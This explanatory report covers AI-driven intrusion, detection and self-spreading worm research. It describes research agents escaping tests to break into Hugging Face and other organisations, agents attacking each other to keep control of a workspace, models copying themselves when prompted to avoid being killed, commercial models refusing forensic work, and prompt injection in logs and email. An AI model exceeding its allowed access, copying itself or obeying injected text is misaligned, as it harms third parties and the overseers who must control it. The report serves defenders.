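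Once the team is confident that a machine is compromised, endpoint detection software can cut its connections to everything except the security team's console. The team then disables the accounts the intruder has used, replaces any passwords and keys it may have copied, and rebuilds the affected machines from clean copies. Skipping a step can undo the others. If the team rebuilds a PC but leaves a stolen password valid, the intruder can log in again.

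Software can isolate a machine in seconds, well before a person has read the alert. But if it did so for each of the 36 alerts that remain in the example, it would disconnect a harmless machine about 20 times a day. A company might accept that for office PCs but still require a person's approval before software disconnects the web shop. Customers no longer fully control some of these decisions. Prinos and Brush (2026), who work for the security company Horizon3.ai, observe in *Closing the Sim-to-Real Gap* that leading endpoint detection products now contain AI components that act alongside the customer's rules and increasingly in place of them.

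### What gives an AI intruder away

AI intruders tend to try many things, and each failure gives the defender a chance to notice them. The argument that long attack chains favour defenders depends on defenders noticing these failures. According to Mittelsteadt and colleagues, layered defences are valuable against AI agents both as barriers and because they slow the agents down and force them to make repeated attempts.

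Delays in responding do more harm when the intruder is fast. Suppose a security team takes an hour to act on an alert. In that time, a person who acts once every five minutes would take 12 actions, while an agent that acts once every five seconds would take 720. The agent also leaves 60 times as many traces, so it may be easier to notice, but much of the damage may be done before anyone reacts. In 2025, the fastest quarter of attacks in Palo Alto Networks' cases copied data out four times as fast as a year earlier. Mittelsteadt and colleagues attribute this to early users of AI, though faster theft could have other causes.

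AI intruders can also work on many targets at once. Security teams usually examine closely only the few attacks that look sophisticated and handle routine ones quickly. If AI agents make sophisticated attacks common, teams would have too many to examine closely. Companies hired to investigate break-ins would also receive many urgent calls at once.

Models seem to have improved less at evading detection than at other attack tasks. Irregular, a company that tests models' hacking abilities, compared GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an evaluation it worked on with OpenAI. Astra's average success rate in long, multi-stage attacks was 59%, up from Sol's 27%, but on short evasion tasks it was 52%, up from 51%. The evasion result is based on few tasks, since Irregular used only 22 short tasks across three categories. It still suggests that a model can become much better at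 breaking in without becoming harder to detect.

### A simulated company with nobody on guard

Claude Mythos Preview completed AISI's 32-step attack on a simulated company network in three of ten attempts in April 2026, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. This was the first evidence that a model could complete an entire intrusion of this kind by itself. Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. Each attempt could use up to 100 million tokens, and AISI expects a larger budget would have produced better results.

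In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished the attack in six of ten attempts. GPT-5.5 finished it in three. With so few attempts, the rise from three to six could be luck, since two equally capable models would differ by at least that much about a quarter of the time. Other results suggest a real improvement. The newer version completed three of ten attempts at Cooling Tower, a simulated attack on industrial equipment that no model had finished before. Epoch AI, a research institute, says the version Glasswing's partners received is much stronger than the early one.

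As in AISI's tests of open-weight models, nobody was defending either network and setting off an alert carried no penalty. The networks also had no defensive tools, and the models started inside the outer defences. AISI concludes that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself, but says it cannot tell whether the model could attack well-defended ones. It plans to add monitoring, endpoint detection and real-time responders to its tests.

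AISI came closer to those conditions when it let several models attack a copy of its own research platform. The copy had the same detection systems as the original, and the agents began with an ordinary researcher's access. One model chained five steps to reach other users' data, for less than £150. AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* reports that a basic commercial alerting system flagged none of the agents' activity. A more advanced system, with sensors on the machines, flagged repeated attempts to obtain credentials and some unexpected traffic.

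An organisation with only the basic system would therefore have noticed nothing. The exercise was meant to find misconfigurations, so it does not show whether a security team would have acted on the better system's alerts before the agent reached the data.

### AI defenders against AI attackers

A contest in 2025 set AI agents against each other on equal terms. Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2025), in *Cybersecurity AI*, used a platform run by Hack The Box, a company that hosts hacking exercises. Each of the two teams in a match had one agent to attack and one to defend, all of them running Claude Sonnet 4. The teams received identical Linux machines with security flaws and had 15 minutes. The defending agent had full control of its own machine, while the attacking agent knew only the address of the other team's. There were 23 matches and so 46 team results:

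| Result | Teams | Rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker got into the other machine | 13 | 28.3% | 17–43% |
| Defender fixed at least one flaw | 25 | 54.3% | 40–68% |
| Defender also kept every service running | 11 | 23.9% | 14–38% |
| In addition, the other team never got in | 7 | 15.2% | 8–28% |

Defenders fixed flaws significantly more often than attackers got in (p = 0.02). That advantage disappeared when defenders also had to keep their services running (p = 0.81). When they had to keep the attacker out as well, attackers succeeded more often, but not significantly so (p = 0.21).

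The contest was too small to provide good evidence against the view that AI inherently favours attackers, although Balassone and colleagues interpret its results that way. If the true rates were 28% for attackers and 15% for complete defence, a study of this size would detect the difference at most about a third of the time. The confidence interval for that comparison runs from a lead of about four percentage points for defenders to a lead of 30 points for attackers, so a large attacker advantage remains possible.

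The contest is more informative about how AI defenders fail. Twelve matches were draws, and only three of the 11 decisive ones involved a captured target file. The other eight were decided by points for keeping services available. Defending agents often lost these points by changing settings unrelated to the flaw, such as those for remote login. People also sometimes had to redirect the agents. Several of the researchers work for Alias Robotics, which makes the software that ran the agents. Sonnet 4 is also now several generations old. The defenders' main job was to repair their machines, so the contest provides little evidence about finding an intruder who is already inside.

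In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues (2026), including some of the same researchers, tested this more directly on larger networks. They ran an AI attacker first alone and then against an AI defender that could strengthen machines, watch for intruders and respond. The attacker's success rate ranged from 41% to 100% without a defender and from 0% to 55% with one. The best arrangement of defenders stopped the attacker completely on a network of six machines and on another of 30. In a military exercise, the attacker went from taking all 16 machines to none.

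A simulated company network was harder to defend. With Claude Opus 4.6 as the defender, the attacker progressed a third as fast and compromised 45% fewer machines. A smaller model, alias2-mini, detected the attacker ten times sooner than Opus 4.6 and removed malware that Opus 4.6 left in place. But it did not replace the stolen passwords, and it locked itself out. With alias2-mini defending, the attacker took 11 of the 13 machines, as many as with no defender. Ranking defenders only by how quickly they detect an intruder would have been misleading, because it would have put alias2-mini first.

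These results probably make the defenders look better than they are. Alias Robotics developed alias2-mini, and a company that sells such exercises supplied the military and company networks. On the smaller networks, the defenders spent the first minutes closing weaknesses, so the results partly measure prevention. Test networks also tend to have much less innocent activity than a working company's network, which makes false alarms easier to avoid. Mittelsteadt and colleagues say AI companies and defenders still need to develop and test AI tools for sorting alerts.

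### The July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face

The best evidence about detection in a working company comes from a break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI was testing its models' hacking abilities when they left their test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the intrusion mainly to an unreleased research model that was running with reduced safeguards and was comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol.

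The first recorded action was at 02:28 UTC on Thursday 9 July and the last at 14:14 on Monday 13 July, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*. The agents spent about two and a half days of that time inside Hugging Face's infrastructure. They gained administrator control of several clusters (groups of servers that work together) in less than 13 hours, according to Willison's account of OpenAI's presentation in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack against Hugging Face*.

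Hugging Face's own monitoring detected the agents. The company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes a system that looks for unusual activity and uses a language model to separate real signals from everyday noise. A combination of these signals revealed the break-in. The company wrote on Thursday 16 July that it had detected the break-in "earlier this week", which suggests Monday, after the agents had spread to several clusters over the weekend.

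Hugging Face's security team ended the intrusion by cutting off network access, then closed the flaw through which the agents had entered, rebuilt the compromised machines, and replaced the affected passwords and keys. The company has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day. The change suggests that a faster response over the weekend might have limited the spread, though the company doesn't say so. The agents had reached some internal datasets and several credentials, but Hugging Face found no sign that they had altered its public models or software.

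AI also sped up the investigation. Analysis agents went through more than 17,000 recorded events to work out what the intruder had touched and which activity was only a decoy. Hugging Face says this took hours instead of days. After commercial models refused the work, the company ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own servers, which also kept the stolen credentials in the logs from being sent outside the company. Investigators eventually recovered about 17,600 actions, and *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face* quotes them as saying that they used the agent's own logs. A human intruder would be less likely to leave such a complete record.

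OpenAI took longer to understand what had happened. When Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July, OpenAI asked it whether OpenAI had been affected, according to Willison. On 19 July OpenAI traced an attack inside its own research systems and began to revoke credentials. The next day it asked Hugging Face to help revoke some Hugging Face credentials and learned that they no longer worked. OpenAI realised only then, a week after the intruder's last action, that the intruder was its own agents.

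CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reports that the behaviour behind the break-in had appeared in OpenAI's research environment more than two months earlier. OpenAI missed some warnings and failed to act on others, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). OpenAI's technical report says the safeguards on its public products would have recognised the activity as unsafe. The company now plans to monitor its research systems more closely, including the models' written reasoning, and to create a central team for incidents. Fortune (2026) reported that the agents had also broken into four accounts on four other services, and that OpenAI said it would notify the owners. At least some of those owners may not have noticed the break-ins themselves.

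The security company Elastic argues that the attack followed a familiar pattern and that its existing detection rules are designed to detect such behaviour. That is plausible, but it is easier to choose the right rules after an attack than before. The claim would be stronger if Elastic showed how many false alarms the same rules raise in an ordinary week.

Hugging Face is also unusually well prepared for such an attack, because its staff work with language models every day and could run a large one on their own servers during an emergency. The wholesaler could not do this and would probably have to pay an outside company to watch its network at night and at weekends.

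### The espionage campaign of 2025

In September 2025, Anthropic detected the campaign that used its Claude Code tool. It disclosed the campaign about two months later and attributed it with high confidence to a group backed by the Chinese state. The attackers had targeted around 30 organisations at the same time. Each target could see only the activity on its own network, but Anthropic could see the wider campaign because all the work passed through its service.

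Anthropic could cut off the attackers' access to the model by closing their accounts. This stops an agent mid-task on every target at once, which no single victim could do. It does not remove backdoors the agent has already installed or invalidate stolen passwords, so the victims still had to search their own networks.

Mittelsteadt and colleagues expect this kind of detection to become less effective because attackers can divide the work between models from different companies, so that no single company sees enough to be suspicious. They cite an experiment in which researchers trying to produce malicious code succeeded 43% of the time when they split the task between an open-weight model and Claude 3 Opus, and 3% of the time when they used either model alone. Both models are old, but attackers have since combined models from Anthropic and OpenAI in a real campaign against the Mexican government.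 If attackers use only open-weight models on their own computers, no supplier can see the activity.

The report proposes an exchange where AI companies, cloud providers and others would share signs of such attacks, and a common format for alerts. It also suggests that AI agents carry a verifiable identifier when they connect to critical infrastructure. An attacker would have no reason to identify its agent honestly, but an operator could then treat any agent without an identifier as suspicious. Either proposal would help only if many organisations took part.

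### Attacks on the defenders' AI

An AI system that reads alerts also reads text that the intruder wrote. Logs contain file names, email subjects and the usernames entered in login attempts. An intruder can put instructions in any of these, which makes prompt injection a threat to defensive tools too. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (Happe, Cito and Wachter, 2026) points out that AI tools for testing security have this weakness. At the wholesaler, the intruder might insert text into a log claiming that the activity was an authorised test and that the model should dismiss the alert.

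The wholesaler can reduce the risk by having a person make the final decision on serious alerts. A simple rule could send every use of a decoy password to a person, whatever the model concludes. The company could also keep the original logs where the model cannot change them, so that someone can check the model's decisions later.

An intruder could also try to make a defensive tool overreact. If software automatically isolates any machine that behaves strangely, an intruder who controls one PC might make the web server look compromised, so that the wholesaler's own software takes the shop offline. The intruder could also generate enough decoy activity to use up the model's budget or bury the alerts that matter. These attacks become less useful if the tool can isolate only a few machines before a person has to approve the next one.

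Taking over the tool itself would be worse. One of the defenders that Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues tested had administrator rights on every machine, so it could strengthen the whole network at once. An intruder who gained control of such an agent would have the same rights and would no longer need to work their way from one machine to the next. A company can avoid that single point of failure by ensuring that the agent that reads untrusted logs can't change anything, and letting a separate program carry out a short list of permitted actions, such as disconnecting a PC.

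## What self-spreading AI software has done in tests

Removing an intruder is harder once it has copied itself to other machines, because any copy the security team misses can break back in. Past worms such as WannaCry spread by repeating attacks that a programmer had written in advance. Several research teams have tested whether a language model can devise its own attacks as it spreads, and whether it can set up a working copy of itself on each machine it takes over.

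### Why one fix no longer stops the worm

A conventional worm carries a fixed list of exploits, often just one. Guan, Blanchard and colleagues point out in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026) that patching the flaws those exploits target has so far been enough to interrupt the spread, even when a worm had several exploits.

An AI-driven worm chooses its attacks for each machine instead of working from such a list. It looks for a likely weakness, tries an attack and uses the result to decide what to try next. It can exploit a bug on one machine and a misconfiguration on another, or log in with a password it found earlier. If the wholesaler installed the fix for a Windows flaw on every PC, that would stop a worm that could exploit only that flaw, but an AI-driven worm could still find the administrator password in the setup script and use it on all of them. Each fix still removes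 one route and keeps the worm out of any machine that had no other weakness. But the wholesaler would need many different fixes, and software makers can't supply all of them.

An AI-driven worm also has to run its model somewhere. If it uses a commercial service, the provider can close the account, as Anthropic did with the espionage group in 2025, but no company can switch off an open-weight model running on machines the worm has taken over.

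### The University of Toronto experiment

Guan and colleagues, mostly at the University of Toronto and the Vector Institute, published the fullest test of such a worm in June 2026. They used an unmodified open-weight model from 2025 that fits on a single data-centre GPU, the type of chip that runs most language models. The program around the model divided each attack into stages, recorded what the model had found and tried, and looked up published information about known flaws. Copies on machines without a GPU sent their prompts to copies on machines with one. The team withheld many details of this program and ran it only on an isolated virtual network.

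The network imitated a company's and had 33 virtual machines, including Linux and Windows servers, workstations and small connected devices. Each machine had at least one planted flaw. Some were well-known bugs with CVE numbers, and others were mistakes such as default passwords. The team ran the worm 15 times, each time releasing it from one machine and letting it work for seven days without human help.

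In an average run, the worm identified 31.3 flaws, gained administrator rights on 23.1 of the 33 machines (70%) and started a copy of itself on 20.4 (62%). Copies made further copies, for seven generations in two of the runs. The paper says that the worm exploited 73.8% of the network, but that figure is 23.1 divided by the 31.3 flaws identified, not by the 33 machines.

For these counts, the researchers included a machine only if the logs and a direct check of that machine agreed. They did not rely on the worm's own records because the worm could change its own code, and sometimes did so after an attack failed.

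Only 44% of exploitation attempts succeeded. In two-thirds of the failures, the model had found the flaw and chosen a suitable technique but then written faulty code or misused a tool. The worm compensated by retrying, often from a different machine. Some machines must have been much harder to breach than others, because about ten remained uncompromised in an average run. If every attempt had an independent 44% chance of success, at least one of three attempts would succeed 82% of the time, and the worm should have taken almost the whole network within a week. The model had particular trouble with web applications, Windows administration and attacks that depended on first finding a password elsewhere.

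The worm was also tested on three flaws that became public in April and May 2026, after the model's training had ended. It gained full control in 41 of 67 attempts (61%). For two of the three flaws, a single document with published exploit instructions was enough. The test therefore measured whether the model could follow new instructions, which is easier than finding a new flaw or working out an exploit from a fix. The result still matters for organisations that patch slowly, because someone can add such a document to the worm's library as soon as it appears, while the median organisation in Verizon's data takes 43 days to finish patching.

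The main runs were easier than a real attack in one respect, because all copies of the worm used a shared pool of GPUs that the researchers provided. They therefore did not test whether the worm could set up its model on a captured machine. In a separate test on machines with their own GPUs, it succeeded in 69% of 32 attempts. Guan and colleagues note that manufacturers have shipped millions of suitable GPUs, but many small companies have none. At the wholesaler, the worm would have to keep contacting a captured machine elsewhere to use its model, and a firewall that blocked unfamiliar outgoing connections might cut it off.

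The worm was also slow. It took about five days to reach half the network because each target required hundreds of exchanges with the model. WannaCry, by comparison, infected hundreds of thousands of computers within days.

### Models that install models

Much of the copying in the Toronto experiment relied on tools the researchers had written. Without these tools, the model kept making errors when it tried to install the worm's program on a new machine, but with them the worm started a copy on 88% of the machines it had taken over. Other researchers have studied how much of this work a model can do itself, including transferring a language model's weights.

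In 2025, Black, Stickland and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute tested five leading models on the skills a model would need to replicate itself, such as obtaining computing power, copying model weights out of a protected system and keeping a copy running. They concluded that the models posed no credible threat of self-replication yet, but could already do many of the steps and were improving rapidly.

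The same year, a team at Fudan University in Shanghai reported that 11 of the 32 AI systems it tested copied themselves after prompts such as "prevent yourself from being killed". Some of those 11 had only 14 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. The experiments showed that ordinary models could copy themselves, but unlike the Toronto study, they did not involve a worm moving through a network of different machines.

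Palisade Research's *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, from May 2026, combined the break-in with the copying. The AI agent had to find and exploit a flaw in a web application, collect login details, and start a language model on the captured machine with a copy of the agent's own program and instructions. The results depended on which model ran the agent:

| Model that ran the attack | Model it installed | Attempts that succeeded |
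|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | Its own weights | 6–19% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Its own weights | 33% |
| GPT-5.4 | A Qwen model | 33% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | A Qwen model | 81% |

Opus 4.6's 81% success rate is for installing an open-weight Qwen model, not for copying itself. The agent had no access to Opus 4.6's own weights, which are on Anthropic's servers. The Qwen model would then have to carry out the next attack, and no Qwen model in the test succeeded more than a third of the time. Later attacks would therefore be less reliable than the first unless the new copies could still consult Opus 4.6.

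The result for Qwen3.6-27B may be more worrying, although the percentage is lower. The model copied itself, needs only one data-centre GPU, and did better than an older model from the same family with more than four times as many parameters. Restricting access to the strongest commercial models would not stop it.

### Anthropic's tests with household devices

Both the Toronto and the Palisade worms needed powerful GPUs. On 12 October 2026, Anthropic published a study of whether a worm could run on cheap household electronics instead, which are numerous and badly protected. The study consisted of separate experiments, which most accounts conflate. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat that doesn't need data centers* explains what each one involved.

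In the first, a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, had to get a language model running on nine types of hardware, including Macs, servers and a gaming PC, and it succeeded on eight.

For the second, the researchers bought 15 off-brand Android TV boxes for about $55 each, connected them and split one model, Gemma4-26B-A4B, across them. Together they produced 0.39 tokens a second. At that speed, a reply of 500 tokens (a few paragraphs) takes about 21 minutes. The model did not attack anything or copy itself in this test.

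The third experiment tested spreading on eight simulated Android devices in Google's cloud, not on real TV boxes. An agent run by GLM-5.2 started on one device and had to reach each of the others, transfer files, and start a small language model there. It reached all eight devices in four of five trials and seven in the other.

Anthropic had made the test much easier than a real attack. The devices accepted debugging connections without a password, so the agent did not have to break in. GLM-5.2 has 744 billion parameters and takes up more than a terabyte, far too much for the simulated devices, so it ran on a separate server throughout. It never copied itself but installed Llama 3.1 8B, a model about a hundredth of its size. According to *A language model on the computer that runs my lights* (Saxton, 2026), Anthropic calls the results an upper bound and says, "We don't yet have a full rogue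 replicator".

None of the other open-weight models that Anthropic tested could complete the sequence unless GLM-5.2 directed them. They could ask a larger model for help, but could not make good use of it. The Straits Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres* reports that models stronger than GLM-5.2 also completed the simplified sequence.

Smaller models may be able to learn from earlier attempts. *AI може да се научи да се разпространява без човешка намеса*, an article in the Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa, reports that new copies succeeded at their tasks 45% of the time on their own and 61% to 84% of the time when they had records of what previous copies had done. A worm could pass on such records without retraining, so later copies might be more reliable than the first.

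The software around the model probably explains why these results differ from those of the Toronto experiment, in which a model on a single GPU took over most of a network. The Toronto program gave the model instructions on what to concentrate on at each stage and did the routine installation work for it. Guan and colleagues argue that such support, more than the model itself, determines what a small model can do. If they are right, a test that gives a small model only basic tools will underestimate what a skilled attacker could do with it.

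### Soft targets

The most common criticism is that the targets were too easy. Michael Bailey, who studies worms at Georgia Tech, told Engadget in *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?* that the exploit in Anthropic's network was trivial. He also objected to calling a model "self-replicating" when its parts are spread over many devices. Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, saw "more than a hint of vendor exaggeration", according to Geo News' *Anthropic warns rogue AI could hijack internet, become impossible to shut down* (2026). Varun Chandrasekaran of the University of Illinois notes in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Warns Of AI 'Worms' Spreading Across Smart Gadgets* (2026) that no outside group has repeated the study, though he found the results unsurprising and in line with similar work.

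Similar objections apply to the Toronto network. Every machine had a planted flaw, whereas a real worm would spend much of its time on machines it could not enter. Every machine could also reach all the others, which Guan and colleagues call a worst case. The network had no endpoint detection, and nobody was monitoring it.

Guan and colleagues reply that they wanted to know whether a small model could reason its way through unfamiliar machines, and removed other obstacles to isolate that question. They say the limits apply to their prototype, not to AI-driven worms in general. This is a reasonable defence of the claim that such a worm is possible, but it does not make the 70% a forecast for any real company. In the contests that Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues ran, adding an AI defender sharply reduced AI attackers' success. Guan's Toronto team has not reported a comparable test.

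The lack of defences may also have masked how easy the worm was to detect. Guan and colleagues deliberately gave it no means of hiding, for fear of helping criminals, and it left regular traces, such as the same stolen logins on one machine after another. They warn that an attacker could also use the model to avoid detection. Nobody has measured how much slower or less successful the worm would be if it had to avoid detection.

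### Large files and slow machines

Critics also doubt that a worm could move something as large as a language model unnoticed. One expert in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* says copying a full model is very different from copying a small worm, and that a model as powerful as Mythos could not feasibly copy itself now. In a monitored company network, a transfer of hundreds of gigabytes would stand out.

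Smaller models reduce this problem but do not remove it. The weights of a model with 26 billion parameters, stored at four bits each, take up about 13 gigabytes. Sending them over a home connection that uploads 10 megabits a second would take almost three hours. TechRadar's *AI model ‘self-replication’ is only months away, Anthropic says* reports that Anthropic expects the worm in its own scenario to have to choose between speed and stealth, because large downloads and unusual traffic between devices would reveal it.

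Anthropic answers that captured machines could download the weights from public sites instead of from each other, and that not every captured machine would need to run a model. The Toronto worm already ran its model only on machines with a GPU. Its other copies had to contact those machines for every decision, and a security team could look for that traffic. Probably nobody would look for it in a private home, so Anthropic thinks device makers and internet providers would have to help stop such a worm.

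Speed is a bigger problem on household devices. Anthropic estimated that, running on the TV boxes, Qwen3.5-9B would take 28 to 51 hours to prepare one new host and Gemma4-26B-A4B would take 71 to 150 hours. It based these estimates on the boxes' speed and the number of tokens its setup tests needed. Tom's Hardware contrasts this pace with that of conventional worms, which can reach tens of thousands of vulnerable machines in minutes.

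The captured devices would also provide little computing power. Kimwolf, a botnet that people built with conventional malware, contained more than two million hijacked devices, mostly Android TV boxes. Anthropic estimates that a fleet of that size could run about 133,000 copies of Gemma4-26B-A4B, each using 15 devices, but that their combined output would equal that of about 40 data-centre GPUs. Anthropic calls its estimates of speed and reach rough because they rest on one type of device and one past botnet.

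This makes household devices a poor source of computing power for an AI, but they can still be used to do damage. In 2016, an attack using the Mirai malware made Amazon, PayPal and Reddit unreachable for many people. Tom's Hardware also suggests that a worm could use ordinary code for routine steps and call on a model only when something unexpected happened. That would remove much of the delay, but nobody has published a test of this on household devices.

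Guan and colleagues accept that the slowness currently gives defenders more time, but expect this advantage to shrink as chips and models become more efficient. Five days is plenty of time to respond for a company whose alerts reach someone the same day. It is much less useful to an organisation that takes two weeks to notice an intruder, the median in Mandiant's cases.

### The forecast for the end of 2026

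Anthropic predicts that models with 30 billion parameters or fewer could complete the whole sequence by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their past rate. It bases this on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many general benchmarks into one score. The forecast assumes that a small model will be as good at this task as a capable larger model with the same score.

By the end of October the forecast had not come true. In Anthropic's tests, small models could do many of the steps but could not reliably complete the whole sequence, and Bailey still described self-replicating models as a future development. Chris Canal, whose company EquiStamp evaluates AI models, told Engadget that he would have expected the danger around the summer of 2027, but that Anthropic may know more than he does.

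Whether AI software can already spread itself also depends on what counts as success. In Palisade's test in May, a model with 27 billion parameters broke into a machine and copied itself there in a third of attempts, with a data-centre GPU to run on. Doing the same on TV boxes would be harder. Even a small model as capable as GLM-5.2 would need days to set up each copy on such slow hardware, and it would have to get past whatever protection the real devices have. Very small models are still unreliable at much easier jobs. Saxton put a model with one billion parameters on the computer that controls his house lights and gave it a list of three devices. It tried to switch on a garage light that was not on the list and does not exist.

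In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, suggested that within a year AI could hijack "the entire internet" with a persistent botnet. The October tests do not support anything on that scale. Jessica Ji of CSET told Geo News that AI spreading by itself is a reasonable possibility to consider, but that nobody yet knows how likely it is.

### Ability and inclination

In most of these tests, the researchers told the agents to spread or built them only to spread. The results therefore measure the agents' ability to spread and provide little evidence about whether a model would start copying itself while doing ordinary work.

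The Fudan tests come closer to measuring whether models are inclined to copy themselves, because the prompts gave the model a reason to do so and let it choose the method. But a prompt about being killed strongly hints that the model should copy itself, and 21 of the 32 systems did not.

AI agents sometimes attack other systems without being told to. ThaiCERT's *Researchers Find AI Agents Creating Malware to Attack Each Other* (2026) describes a test in which Anthropic gave three groups of Claude agents conflicting jobs on the same machine. Each group had to convert a program from Python into a different language, and the groups began to attack one another to keep control of the workspace. The agents behind the Hugging Face break-in also went well beyond their assigned test. An agent might copy itself for a similar reason, such as to get help finishing a task, but neither case tested this.

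When a criminal launches the worm, the AI's own tendency to spread hardly matters, because the criminal supplies the goal. Chandrasekaran considers people who use AI to improve their attacks the biggest current threat. An AI's tendency to spread without being told to matters more for accidents, and for AI companies that run many capable agents on their own powerful computers.

### Worms made of text

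A worm can use AI to spread without carrying a model, because many targets already use one. In 2024, Stav Cohen, Ben Nassi and Ron Bitton built Morris II, a worm that consists of text. TechRadar's *Researchers create AI "worms" able to spread between systems* describes how it spread between AI email assistants. An assistant stored a message containing hidden instructions with the user's other mail. When the assistant later used that message to write a reply, it followed the instructions and copied them into the reply, which passed them to the next assistant. In tests, the worm extracted social security and credit card numbers.

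This is prompt injection that copies itself, and requiring a person to approve outgoing messages would limit it too.

The essay *Personality self-replicators* raises a related possibility but does not report a test. Agents built with tools such as OpenClaw, a framework for AI agents that work over long periods, are largely defined by text files of about 50 kilobytes. Such an agent could move to a new machine by copying those files and using a model that somebody else hosts. This would avoid the large transfers that critics expect to expose a worm, but the model's supplier could cut it off. The worm might then steal another customer's access key, and Guan and colleagues mention a flaw in OpenClaw that allowed the theft of such keys.

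### Events outside the laboratory

Anthropic said in October that fully autonomous, self-replicating AI did not yet exist, and the real incidents so far have been other kinds of break-in. In *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had reached the internet during security tests and gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. Like the break-in at Hugging Face, these incidents show that AI agents can enter real networks that nobody meant them to attack. But a model running on its developer's servers can do that without copying itself, so these incidents are weak evidence about worms.

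AI has also reduced the work needed to build conventional worms. Willison (2026) quotes an announcement of a demonstration worm called WeWorm from Calif, the company that reported the PHP attack. WeWorm spreads between phones through calls on the messaging service WeChat, and the victim does not have to answer. Working with AI, Calif's team found the flaw and wrote the first exploit in about two days, then built the worm in another week. The company says such a worm used to take a larger team months.

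WeWorm uses a specific exploit instead of working out a new attack for each phone, so it avoids the slow setup and large files of the AI-driven worms. Fixing the flaw it uses would stop it, if the fix reached phones before a similar worm did.

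## How detection changes the spread of a worm

A worm keeps spreading as long as each infected machine infects more than one other before defenders disconnect it. Defenders can slow it by leaving fewer machines open to infection, or by finding and disconnecting infected machines sooner. A simple model from epidemiology shows how much of each they would need.

### A model of an outbreak

Epidemiologists use this model for diseases that people can catch more than once. It needs three numbers:

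- b is the number of other machines that one infected machine infects per day at the start, when all the others are clean and vulnerable.
- c is the rate at which defenders remove infected machines. If c is 0.5 per day, a machine stays infected for two days on average.
- h is the share of machines that defenders have hardened, so that the worm cannot get in.

A machine counts as removed once it can no longer attack others, so cutting its network connection is enough, even if nobody rebuilds it until the following week.

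If I is the share of all machines that are infected at a given moment, its rate of change per day is:

b × I × (1 − h − I) − c × I

The first part gives new infections, and the brackets contain the share of machines that the worm could still enter. The second part gives removals. At the start I is tiny, so the worm gains machines at rate b(1 − h) and loses them at rate c. It dies out if b(1 − h) is below c. Hardening half the machines therefore helps as much as removing infected ones twice as fast.

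### The Toronto worm's pace

The experiment by Guan and colleagues provides a value for b. Their worm started from one machine on a network of 33 and took about five days to reach half of them. Nobody removed it, so c was zero. In the model, the ratio of infected to clean machines then grows by the same factor every day. It rose from 1:32 to about 1:1 in five days, so it doubled daily:

b = ln(32) / 5 ≈ 0.69 per day

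To make such a worm die out, defenders would have to remove infected machines in less than 1.4 days on average. If they had hardened half the machines, they would have 2.9 days.

If removal takes longer than that, the number of infected machines settles at the level where new infections balance removals. The table gives that level as a share of all machines, assuming the worm can reinfect cleaned machines.

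| Average time to removal | No machines hardened | Half of the machines hardened |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | Worm dies out | Worm dies out |
| 2 days | 28% stay infected | Worm dies out |
| 3 days | 52% | 2% |
| 5 days | 71% | 21% |
| 14 days | 90% | 40% |

The middle column also gives the share of machines that defenders would have to harden to stop the worm if they didn't speed up removal. If removal takes 14 days, Mandiant's median for discovering an intruder, an organisation would have to harden more than 90% of its machines. If removal takes three days, the share falls to just over half.

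Reinfection is a realistic assumption for an AI-driven worm. The Toronto copies shared every password they found, and Guan and colleagues warn that surviving copies can break back into machines that defenders have cleaned. If defenders closed every route into each machine they cleaned, the worm would eventually run out of targets. But with a removal time of three days, it would first have infected just over 80% of the machines, so a worm that destroys files as soon as it arrives would still damage most of the network.

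These figures illustrate the model and do not predict what would happen in a real company. The Toronto worm's early growth was also closer to a straight line than to daily doubling. It took about 15 machines in five days, or three a day, even when there were few copies. If the first copy infects three machines in a day, defenders would have to remove it within about eight hours to prevent an outbreak. Later, when each copy infects fewer new machines, they would have more time than the model suggests. The experiment therefore gives a stronger reason to catch the first infected machine than the 1.4-day figure does.

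### What the model leaves out

The model treats the speed of spread and the speed of removal as independent, but a worm can be designed to spread more slowly so that it is harder to detect. If a fast version spreads at the Toronto pace and goes unnoticed for one day, each copy infects 0.69 other machines and the worm dies out. A stealthier version that spreads half as fast but goes unnoticed for four days infects about 1.4 machines per copy, so it keeps spreading. TechRadar reports that Anthropic thinks this trade-off favours the defender, which is true only if hiding slows the worm by a larger factor than it delays discovery.

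Removal also speeds up once defenders know what to look for. The Toronto worm added its own login keys to machines and sent regular messages over unusual network ports. A security team that found these signs on one machine could search all the others for them the same day. The average removal time would fall sharply after the first discovery, but the model does not include this effect.

A small team can fall behind a worm, however. Suppose the wholesaler has 450 machines and its IT staff can clean ten a day. At the Toronto pace, a worm on more than about 15 machines would infect new ones faster than the staff could clean them. Starting from one machine and doubling daily, it would reach that number in just under four days. Software that isolates machines automatically has no such limit, so a company that might face a worm has more reason to accept the occasional disconnected office PC.

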